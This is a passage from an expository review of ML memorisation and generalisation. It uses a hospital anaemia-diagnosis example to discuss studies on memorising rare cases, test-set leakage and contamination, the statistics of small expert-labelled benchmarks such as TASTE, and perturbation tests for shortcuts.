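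The theory also predicts that some memorised examples should each help with a few similar new cases. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of images from the same class, one from the training set and one from the test set. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and to raise accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 35 in MNIST (handwritten digits, which vary much less).

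The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, or almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images from these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.4 of them, so the removed training images had helped almost exclusively with test images that closely resembled them.

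Some of the benefit came from how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. A hospital would overestimate the value of memorising in the same way if its test set included second visits by patients in its training set. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

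Most memorised examples had no visible use. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them belonged to a pair. A larger test set would probably have revealed more pairs, but the low share fits Feldman's argument that a model must store many useless labels to keep the useful ones.

### Combining memorised pieces

In Feldman's theory, a memorised label helps only with cases of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with new combinations of what the model has memorised. The paper's theorem concerns a linear model, which adds up one weight for each feature in a case. Some features are common and most are rare, and each training score includes random noise with variance σ².

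Suppose a hospital scores patients' risk of complications. Common features appear in many records, so the model can estimate their weights accurately. One record with the rare condition A has a score of 7. The common features account for 4 of this, so the model has to give A a weight of 3 to fit the record exactly. The same subtraction on a record with the rare condition B gives B a weight of 2. For a new patient with both conditions, the model adds 5 to the common features' total, although no training record contained both.

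The subtraction works if frequencies fall off quickly enough, because most records then contain at most one rare feature and so leave only one unknown. Zhou and colleagues prove that the model still does well on cases that combine t rare features, even if each feature appeared only once in training. The rare features add an error of about σ²t, up to a logarithmic factor, because each stored weight contains the noise of the one record it came from.

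The theorem assumes that the model can combine what it has learned, since a linear model only adds. Such a model would give the wrong answer for two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Neural networks can represent such interactions, but they are not guaranteed to combine separate pieces correctly, so Zhou and colleagues tested several network designs on a simple task. Each case consisted of three pictures of handwritten digits, and the network had to give their sum. In the 32,000 training cases, the digit 0 appeared 77,435 times and the digit 8 only 955 times. The researchers varied the number of 9s in the training data, then tested the networks on cases with at least one 9. Most of these cases were combinations that did not appear in the training data.

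Three of the designs processed each picture separately, combined the results at the end, and did well. A fourth mixed the three pictures from its first layer onwards and did much worse.

Zhou and colleagues then added ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and put each into exactly one training case. They tested the networks on cases containing two of these characters. For comparison, they repeated the training with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that kept the networks from fitting every training case exactly. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better.

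| Network design | Memorised the training data | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pictures, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate pictures, linear final layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate pictures, two-layer final network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Pictures mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The mixed design also fitted its training data almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.002, so memorising was not enough without a suitable architecture. The experiment is limited because the test reused the same ten images, so the networks had to combine stored pieces but did not have to recognise a new drawing of a rare character. Weight decay also affects more than memorisation, so some of the difference between the columns may come from its other effects.

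Pretrained language models can reuse memorised facts too, though less reliably. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented facts about people and works, such as the name of a person's mother, and trained a model to link each pair of names through a meaningless token. After 20 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about these facts. After one more pass, on half of the facts in a single normal wording, it correctly answered 76%, including questions in new wordings.

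Questions that required combining two facts were harder. The model had to work out where a person's child had studied from one fact about the family and another about the school. Accuracy was 14% without rote learning of the family facts, stayed there after 5, 10 or 15 passes, and rose to 36% after 20. This is weak evidence that rote learning helps, because the gain appeared at only one training length. The model also scored 95% when given both facts, so storing them was evidently not the main difficulty.

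### When storing exceptions protects a shortcut

The strongest contrary evidence concerns data in which a simple but wrong rule fits most cases. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. A model can learn to recognise the animal or, more easily, the background. If it relies on the background, it gets the few cows on sand wrong, and training on those errors should teach it to recognise the animal instead. But if each photograph also has incidental details, such as an odd patch of pixels, the model can use them to memorise the exceptions. Its training error then falls to zero, so training no longer corrects its reliance on the background.

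Bayat and colleagues simulated training cases in which the background matched the animal 90% of the time. Without incidental details, the model learned the background first, then corrected itself and did well on new cases where the background didn't match. With incidental details, it memorised the mismatched training cases and failed on new ones. Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear models with large training sets. If there are enough incidental details and the background is easy enough to learn, the model gets every training case right but classifies new cases by background alone, so it gets half of them wrong when the background is random.

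The hospital could have the same problem with the cell-size rule. Suppose it added ten patients to the training data who lack both iron and B12 and have normal-sized cells. A model given only the three blood measurements would have to use ferritin and B12 to fit these patients. If the records also contained dates, ages and dozens of other test results, the model could instead identify the ten patients by those details and keep the cell-size rule for everyone else.

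Benchmarks with known shortcuts show how large the damage can be. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training reached 95.6% accuracy overall but 47.2% on the worst-performing group. Bayat and colleagues' method first trains two networks on random halves of the data and uses each to predict the other half. The final model is then trained with more weight on the cases these held-out predictions get wrong. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 90.5% and lowered overall accuracy to 92.4%. On a similar test with birds, it also reduced estimated memorisation. These results can't prove that memorisation caused the failures, because the method also changes how much each case counts. The simulation is better evidence, since only the incidental details differed.

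Incidental details can also help. In another simulation, Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit a curve through noisy labels and varied only the amount of incidental detail. A model given a little detail learned the true curve and used the detail to memorise the noise, which did not harm its predictions on new cases. A model given ten times as much relied on the detail and learned the curve only partly. A model given none fitted a curve through every noisy label and predicted badly between the training points.

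### Training for too long

Fine-tuned language models can lose flexibility through memorisation while their test accuracy stays the same. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* by measuring perplexity as well as accuracy. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

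Ruan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared it after 3 and 10 passes through the data. After 10 passes, its perplexity on the reference solutions to new problems was about 4.5 times as high, but its accuracy was slightly higher too, at 76.4% against 75.6%. The model had become very confident in particular ways of writing a solution, but it could still reach the right answer with a solution that differed from the reference.

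Across six other, less familiar collections of problems, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, though accuracy fell by 5.9 points on one and rose by 1.8 on another. When Ruan and colleagues put a harmless opening sentence before the solution, such as a promise to work through the problem together, the later version scored 1.7 points lower on average than the earlier one. It also gained less from repeated attempts, because its answers varied less.

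These losses are small, and they come from comparing a short training run with a long one. Longer training also changes a model in ways other than how much it has memorised. Averaging the parameters of the two versions gave 78.5% on the familiar test and 61.4% on the others, better than either version alone, which suggests that developers can avoid the loss.

In an experiment close to the situation of scarce expert labels, Ruan and colleagues trained the model on 300 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, and tested it on the rest. Between the second pass and the tenth, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%, while perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% if the model saw them. Heavy memorisation of a small dataset can therefore occur without lowering accuracy, but in this case there was little accuracy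 to lose.

Stopping training when validation results are best does not prevent memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on at most 5,000 examples and counted how many training passages they could reproduce word for word. The count often rose sharply before validation results reached their best. Short phrases matching the training text appeared even earlier, and stopping when these became frequent reduced copying with little loss in performance. This can help protect patients' privacy, but the count covers only copied text, not memorised diagnoses.

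### A rule and its exceptions in one network

A model can memorise wrong labels and still apply the correct rule to new cases. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small network from scratch to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. One example gave the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, the network reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

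The model learned the rule before the exceptions. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled examples, although it had been trained only on wrong answers for them. It began to give those wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps.

For the mislabelled examples, Du and colleagues then read off the first digit of the answer the trained network would give if each layer were its last. At layer 2, this digit was correct about 50% of the time and was the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, it was the memorised wrong digit almost every time, so the network had often computed the correct digit and then replaced it.

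The override came from small changes to neurons that also took part in addition. For example, 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training label was 6108. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums in this range. Memorising the wrong label cut its response to this example from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its general pattern much the same. When Du and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with those from an early stage of training, the network lost much of its memory of the wrong labels but could still add.

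In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" It has to identify the mentor to work out the answer from the facts, but doesn't need to do so to repeat a memorised wrong answer. Yet removing the mentor's identity from the network's internal state also weakened its recall of wrong answers. The memorised wrong answers depended on the steps of the rule, so trying to erase those answers could also damage the rule.

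This is partly reassuring for a hospital with a few mislabelled records. Du and colleagues had about 38,000 correct examples of an exact rule, and they got similar results with 2% and 10% of labels wrong. They acknowledge that generalisation eventually collapses as the share of wrong labels grows. A network trained on 200 records from experts who disagree might never learn the rule that the exceptions are supposed to modify.

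### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples first and learns the rule much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training examples long before they did well on new ones.

One explanation is that a network can fit such data either by storing the answers or by learning a general method. It learns to store the answers sooner, but this requires larger parameters. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so it gradually favours the general method, even after the training score has reached 100%.

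Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They time memorising by training a network on random answers, which it can only memorise. They time generalising by training it on half of all division problems for a given limit and measuring how long it takes to solve 99% of the other half.

The outcome depended on the size of the network. The smallest networks neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store every answer, because generalising was faster than memorising. In still larger networks, memorising was faster and grokking appeared. The size at which memorising became faster closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten limits between 97 and 139. However, grokking typically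 began in networks about a third smaller than this measure predicted.

Memorising takes less time when the data fill a smaller share of the network's capacity. A few hundred labels fill very little of a large model, even at the capacity of 0.8 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in their networks. If fine-tuned models also learn first by whichever of memorising and generalising is faster, scarce labels make them more likely to memorise first.

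That extrapolates from small networks trained from scratch on exact arithmetic, and even there the predictions were only approximate. The fitted curves predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok for limits above about 168, but Song and Ye found five cases between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

Grokking shows that a model with a perfect training score and a poor test score can still improve on the test with more training, but it does not follow that developers should keep training in the hope of this. The arithmetic networks were trained on half of all possible problems, a far larger share of the task than 200 patients represent. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, longer fine-tuning made performance on unfamiliar problems slightly worse.

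### What separates helpful from harmful memorisation

The theories of Feldman and of Bayat and colleagues are compatible because they make different assumptions. Feldman assumes that a rare disease is an exception no available rule covers, and that future patients come from the same mix as past ones. Bayat and colleagues assume that the model could have learned a rule that covers the exceptions, and that the mix changes. The hospital therefore needs to know which kind of exception its model has memorised.

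Memorisation scores can help if the hospital looks at them by group. Feldman's theory predicts a high score for the only patient with a rare disease, and that patient's label is worth keeping if the haematologist is confident of it. High scores for all ten patients who lack both iron and B12 are a warning, because the model should be able to learn what they have in common from any nine and get the tenth right. If it can't, it is probably storing each patient separately. Ten examples may also be too few for a difficult rule, or their labels may be inconsistent, so a haematologist should read the records before anyone concludes that the model is using a shortcut.

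Influence scores show whether a stored label is useful. If a record improves the model's diagnoses of similar patients outside the training data, memorising it has helped. If it changes only the diagnosis of its own patient, it may be an outlier, a mistake, or a case of a disease that no test patient had. More labels for that disease would show which, and could also let the model learn a rule instead of storing a single example.

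## What can a held-out score prove when experts have labelled only a few hundred cases?

A held-out score on a few hundred cases can show that a model does better than guessing on new cases of the same kind. It is usually too imprecise to rank two good models, and it is poor evidence of generalisation if copies of the test cases were in the training data. Where experts disagree, the score measures agreement with the experts who labelled the cases, and they may be wrong.

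### Random splits and leakage

The simplest held-out test is a random sample of the labelled cases. The hospital could train on 150 of its 200 records and test on the other 50. The score then estimates accuracy on other patients from the same clinics, laboratory and months, diagnosed by the same haematologist.

The estimate is fair only if the records are separate cases. Suppose the 200 records came from 100 patients who each visited twice and had the same diagnosis both times. For any visit in the test set, the patient's other visit has a 150/199 chance, or about 75%, of being in the training set. A model that recognised returning patients, repeated their earlier diagnosis, and answered "iron deficiency" for everyone else would score about 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90% on the test set, but it would be right for only 60% of new patients.

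Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test that a real new case would not provide. Near-duplicate images split between the training and test sets cause it, as do exam questions written from one template by changing the patient's age and sex. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reports that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields. In its case study on predicting civil wars, complex models lost their large advantage over a decades-old statistical method once the errors were corrected.

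The remedy is to decide which records belong together and keep them on the same side of the split. Different groupings answer different questions:

| Split | What stays on one side | Question it answers for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | How accurate is the model on more records from this pool? |
| Grouped | All records of one patient, or all cases from one template | How accurate is it on patients it has never trained on? |
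| By source | All records from one hospital, laboratory or expert | Does it work elsewhere, or by another haematologist's standards? |
| By time | All records after a certain date | Will it work on next year's patients? |

A stricter split tests a more useful kind of generalisation, but with less data. If the records come from two laboratories, holding one out tests the model on 100 patients but only one new laboratory, and the next laboratory could be quite different.

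Splitting by time also prevents a model from recalling outcomes, provided its training ended before they were known. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models papers and citation records from before a cutoff date and asked them to predict later citations and prizes without internet access. For prizes, the researchers also asked about older papers, whose results the models could have memorised. If memory had helped much, the models should have done better on these. Seven of the 11 models did better on the newer papers, three did worse, and one scored zero on both.

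Ye and colleagues consider these differences a strong argument for testing on papers from after the cutoff, but the differences don't measure how much the models had memorised. Several models scored under 4% on the older papers, when picking one of the four prize levels at random would give 25%, so something other than memory must have affected their scores. The older and newer papers may also have differed in difficulty or in how many had won prizes.

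### Using the same test again and again

A test also loses its value if a developer keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose the hospital trains 20 versions of its model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests all of them on the same 50 records. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score a little over 80% by luck, and the hospital will choose it. Similar versions make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

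The usual safeguard is to choose between versions on a separate validation set and run the final test once. With 200 labels, a three-way split leaves few for each purpose. Cross-validation uses the labels more efficiently, because each one serves once as a test. The hospital divides its records into five parts, keeping each patient's records together. It then trains five models, leaving out a different part each time, and tests each model on the part left out. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 5 points, compared with 10 points for a single test on 50 records. But if the hospital uses these scores to pick a version, it still needs some untouched records for the final test.

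### Contamination

The hospital can keep its own test records out of training, but it can't do the same for a public test that was already online when a developer collected pretraining text. Test questions can enter the training data as copied files, or through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. The obvious way to find this contamination is to search the training data, but most leading developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

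In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three such methods on MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best.

They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This was true of 13.8% of them. A match shows only that a model could have trained on the question, since they searched the web and not any model's training data. The rates for single subjects are very uncertain. Philosophy's 66.7% is six questions out of nine, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 93%. The paper also estimates that contamination added 4 percentage points to accuracy, but it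 does so by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing scores on flagged and clean questions.

GPT-4o then reworded 100 other questions to describe their subjects indirectly, and the six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a starting accuracy of 66.0%, and so a fall of 11.5 points, although both starting averages should describe the same answers. Accuracy would be expected to fall if the models had memorised the original wording, but also if the new wording was harder or less clear.

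For the third method, Reddy and Karmakar hid either one word of a question or one of its wrong options and asked models to fill it in. They counted the question as contaminated if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. On average, models did so for 72.5% of the questions. The paper compares this with a rate near zero for random guessing, which is too low a baseline because anyone who knows some medicine can complete "small red cells and low ferritin suggest iron ____" without having read the sentence before. Tests of verbatim reproduction have the same problem.

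DeepSeek-R1 restored no hidden word or option exactly in 1,026 attempts, and it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the model had stored the test's ideas but not its wording. A fault in how they read its answers seems at least as likely to explain these results.

All three methods would be more convincing with a control group of questions that the models cannot have trained on. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* proposes such a control for research papers. A model receives only a paper's title and authors and has to recall the contents. A second model, whose training ended before the paper appeared, does the same task. Its score shows how much a model can get right by guessing, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence of memory.

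### How TASTE turns expert opinion into a test

New test cases avoid most of these problems, but labelling them can take a lot of work and still provide little certainty, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows. *TASTE* tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the test uses researchers' opinions as its labels.

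The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was given 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and it inferred questions that might have motivated them. After some additions and filtering, 45 questions remained, and the same model wrote three new proposals for each one, 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals. For each question, four of them independently scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. These four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and revised their scores.

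Baig and colleagues turned these scores into pairs of proposals, each labelled with one researcher's preference. They kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least 2 points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

The selection was necessary because the researchers' first opinions agreed barely more often than coin flips would. Before discussion, a preference matched that of a researcher in the other pair 53% of the time, against 50% for coin flips. After discussion, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time. Discussion alone doesn't explain the improvement, because agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but that rise could be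 chance because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was hard to reach. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and more discussion may not settle that kind of disagreement.

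### What 92 pairs can settle

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of the pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

and the 95% interval would be 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 50% to 70%. Fable 5 could therefore be barely better than a coin flip, or nearly as good as the researchers. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many pairs.

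A developer planning such a test can work out the required size in advance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of telling it apart from guessing, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. The number of pairs needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

With 92 labelled pairs, a test at the 5% significance level has only about a 48% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from guessing. An 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one with 65% requires about 1,470 pairs for each model if they are tested on separate pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs reduces the number needed, because only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong help to separate them.

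The pairs are also not independent. The 50 proposals appear in an average of 3.7 pairs each, and some appear in ten, so one researcher's unusual score for one proposal could affect up to ten labels, or 11% of the test. The true margin of error is therefore probably wider than 10 points.

The number of models tested also affects what their scores can prove. Baig and colleagues plot results for 19 models, whose scores range from about 41% to 60%. If the models' preferences were unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, we would expect the worst of the 19 to score about 40% and the best about 60%. The overall scores alone are therefore no evidence that any of the models can judge proposals.

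There is some other evidence that Fable 5 can. When it reasoned more before answering, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Baig and colleagues report a score of 69%, with an interval of about 58% to 80%. That is clearly above chance, although some subset will usually have a higher score than the full set.

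If Fable 5 got 69% of those 74 pairs right and 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. In each of these 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by this anyway. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. A single average can hide a group of cases on which a model does badly, and 18 pairs are too few to measure accuracy on such a group well.

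### How high a score could go

A score of 60% should be judged against how often the experts themselves agree with the labels, which Baig and colleagues estimate at 77%. To get this figure, they took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who provided the label, and checked whether the higher-scoring proposal was the one the label favoured. They could make this comparison for 85 of the 92 pairs. For 50 pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

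The estimate of 77% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 17 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 30 if the two results are treated as independent. The researchers probably did better, but it isn't clear by how much.

Agreement of 77% does not mean that a model can score no higher than 77%. Suppose there is a majority view on every pair, and each researcher independently shares it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

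a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a is 0.77, q is about 0.87. A model that always gave the majority view would match 87% of the labels and so beat the typical researcher. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to predict the mistakes and personal tastes of whoever provided each label. With the original agreement of 53%, a perfect judge of the majority view would score only 62%, and we would need about 130 pairs to distinguish that judge from random guessing. The calculation is rough, since some pairs are easier than others and the most confident researchers may be more reliable than their colleagues.

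Getting a second opinion on every case is often too expensive. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot flawed experiments in 1,099 machine-learning proposals extracted from papers submitted to a conference. Their main labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had read the full papers, including the results. To get labels based on the proposals alone, they recruited 12 researchers, but cost and availability limited these labels to 327 proposals, with one expert each. On average, the 12 models they tested approved 74.0% of the proposals that were unsound by the reviewers' scores and 64.8% of those the experts labelled unsound.

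SoundnessBench also shows why overall accuracy can mislead. Llama 3.3 approved 98% of the unsound proposals and 99.4% of the sound ones, yet its accuracy was about 59% because 58% of the proposals are sound. When Ho and colleagues told models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected every one. A score should therefore come with separate rates for each kind of case and the exact instructions the model received.

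Both tests leave out borderline cases. Ho and colleagues dropped proposals with middling scores or divided reviewers, and Baig and colleagues dropped pairs with close scores. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results apply only to clear cases. In medicine, borderline cases are often the ones a doctor would want help with.

### Objections to TASTE

One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. Researchers had 90 minutes to score the 15 proposals in a group of five questions and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models typically used between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens for their reasoning and answers. With more time, the researchers might have agreed with each other more often, and the models might have agreed with the researchers more often. Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning, which fits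 this objection, but most of the other models did not improve in the same way.

The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the researchers revised their scores after talking to a colleague, while the models worked alone. The 77% estimate for researchers is based on those revised scores, on pairs selected for strong opinions. One researcher working alone on an ordinary pair would probably do much worse, given the 53% agreement before discussion.

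TASTE measures agreement with experts, but nobody trained a model on its labels, so its scores can't show whether expert labels teach research judgement that generalises. Baig and colleagues came closest to testing this when they put some researchers' preferences into the prompt as examples and tested the models on proposals for other questions. The examples helped only some models. In their written explanations, models often relied on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The labels for the examples and the test proposals came from the same group of ten people. Holding out researchers as well as questions would have shown whether the examples taught anything beyond personal taste.

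### Unpublished problems with answers that can be checked

Scores are easier to interpret when experts can supply definite, unpublished answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems with such answers, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and code execution, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

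Even fifty problems are enough for a strong conclusion here, because the answers are numbers and guessing them would give a score near zero. For a score of 49 out of 50, the 95% interval is about 89% to almost 100%. Twenty months earlier, the *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the best models of the time could not solve most of its research-level problems.

Many of the problems are variations on published work. One asks for a quantity in a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, based on a paper that covered the five-dimensional case. Solving it means finding the method, adapting the equations, writing a program to solve them and handling points where they break down. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper but got the wrong answer because they used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

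Chandra and colleagues also ran the test without web search, and GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 49 problems it had solved with search, and no new ones. If web search made no real difference, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the drop may be due to chance. Most of the other models' scores also changed little. Since many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of it.

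That is plausible, but a capable model could also rederive some of the formulas. The evidence for recall is strongest for a problem whose notation is explained only in a background paper, because a model can't derive somebody else's choice of symbols. On this account, the models both memorised and generalised, recalling a published method and applying it to a case with no published answer. The test shows that they can extend known techniques, but not that they can invent new ones, because the problems did not require it.

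Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model was right in all of these cases. On a test of 50 problems, each wrong label lowers a correct model's score by 2 percentage points, so a few would have made the model look less accurate than it was. Rechecking only the answers that a model appears to get wrong can bias its score upwards, but the risk is small here because a model and an expert who both make mistakes will rarely arrive at the same long number.

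Even new problems can leak. Some experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that information about the answers reached a model's developer. One solution appeared in print after the experiments ended. The problems are now online, so a future model that scores 49 out of 50 may have trained on them.

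## Which changes to a test reveal that a model has learned a shortcut?

A change to a test reveals a shortcut if it separates the shortcut from the real reason for the label. A tester can change something that should not matter and check that the answer stays the same, or change something that should matter and check that the answer changes accordingly. An ordinary held-out test usually doesn't separate the shortcut from the real reason, because they occur together in the test cases just as they did in training.

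The hospital's patient with ordinary iron deficiency has a cell volume of 73, ferritin of 9 and B12 of 350. The table shows four changes to this record and how each affects the output of the cell-size rule and the two combined rules.

| Change to the record | Correct answer | Cell-size rule | Two rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record number and date | Iron deficiency | Right | Right |
| Cell volume from 73 to 90 | Iron deficiency | Wrong: "other cause" | Right |
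| Ferritin from 9 to 90 | Other cause | Wrong: "iron deficiency" | Right |
| B12 from 350 to 120 | Both deficiencies | Half right: iron only | Right |

The cell-size rule would pass any number of tests that change only the record numbers, because those tests don't change the cell size. A tester therefore needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. The haematologist can help by listing features that usually accompany a disease but aren't the reason for the diagnosis.

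The first two changes keep the old label, so the hospital can make such cases without asking for new diagnoses. The other two need a new label, and a haematologist should also confirm that a real patient could have those results. Fifty edited versions of one record are still evidence about only one patient.

### New wording and new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's went from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered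 scores more than changing the names.

Critics dispute whether these falls are real. The paper's significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. The critics proposed a test that allows for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the falls are not statistically significant on the critics' assumptions. A hospital with 50 test records would have even more trouble showing that a small fall is real. It should compare each record with its own edited versions, so that differences between patients don't affect the result.

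Adding an irrelevant remark had a bigger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, from 92.7% to 77.4%.

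Some of these questions are less clear than the kiwi one. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. The models compared what was left after the donation and answered $39, but a person might do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned for a reason. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

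### Minimal pairs

A model could pass the kiwi test by ignoring every remark that looks like an afterthought. A test can guard against this with a minimal pair, two cases that differ in one detail and have different correct answers.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with exceptions, includes cases of this kind. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and block A is heavy, so the model should conclude that block A is on the table. If the tester adds that block A is an exception to the rule, the model should withdraw that conclusion. A good test includes both additions that change the answer, as here, and additions that don't, as in the kiwi problem. Otherwise, a model could pass by always acting on additions or always ignoring them.

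Scoring by pair, where a model must diagnose both records correctly, makes shortcuts easier to detect. If the records in each pair are identical except that ferritin is 9 in one and 90 in the other, the cell-size rule gives both the same diagnosis, so it gets 50% of the records right but none of the pairs. Guessing at random between two answers would get 25% of the pairs right. The haematologist can probably label the second record of a pair quickly, having just read the first.

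### Altered rules

Another approach keeps the type of task and changes its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks. They called the new versions counterfactual tasks, a use of the word unrelated to leaving out training examples. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. To add 36 and 47, a person adds 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, then writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 84, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives 83.

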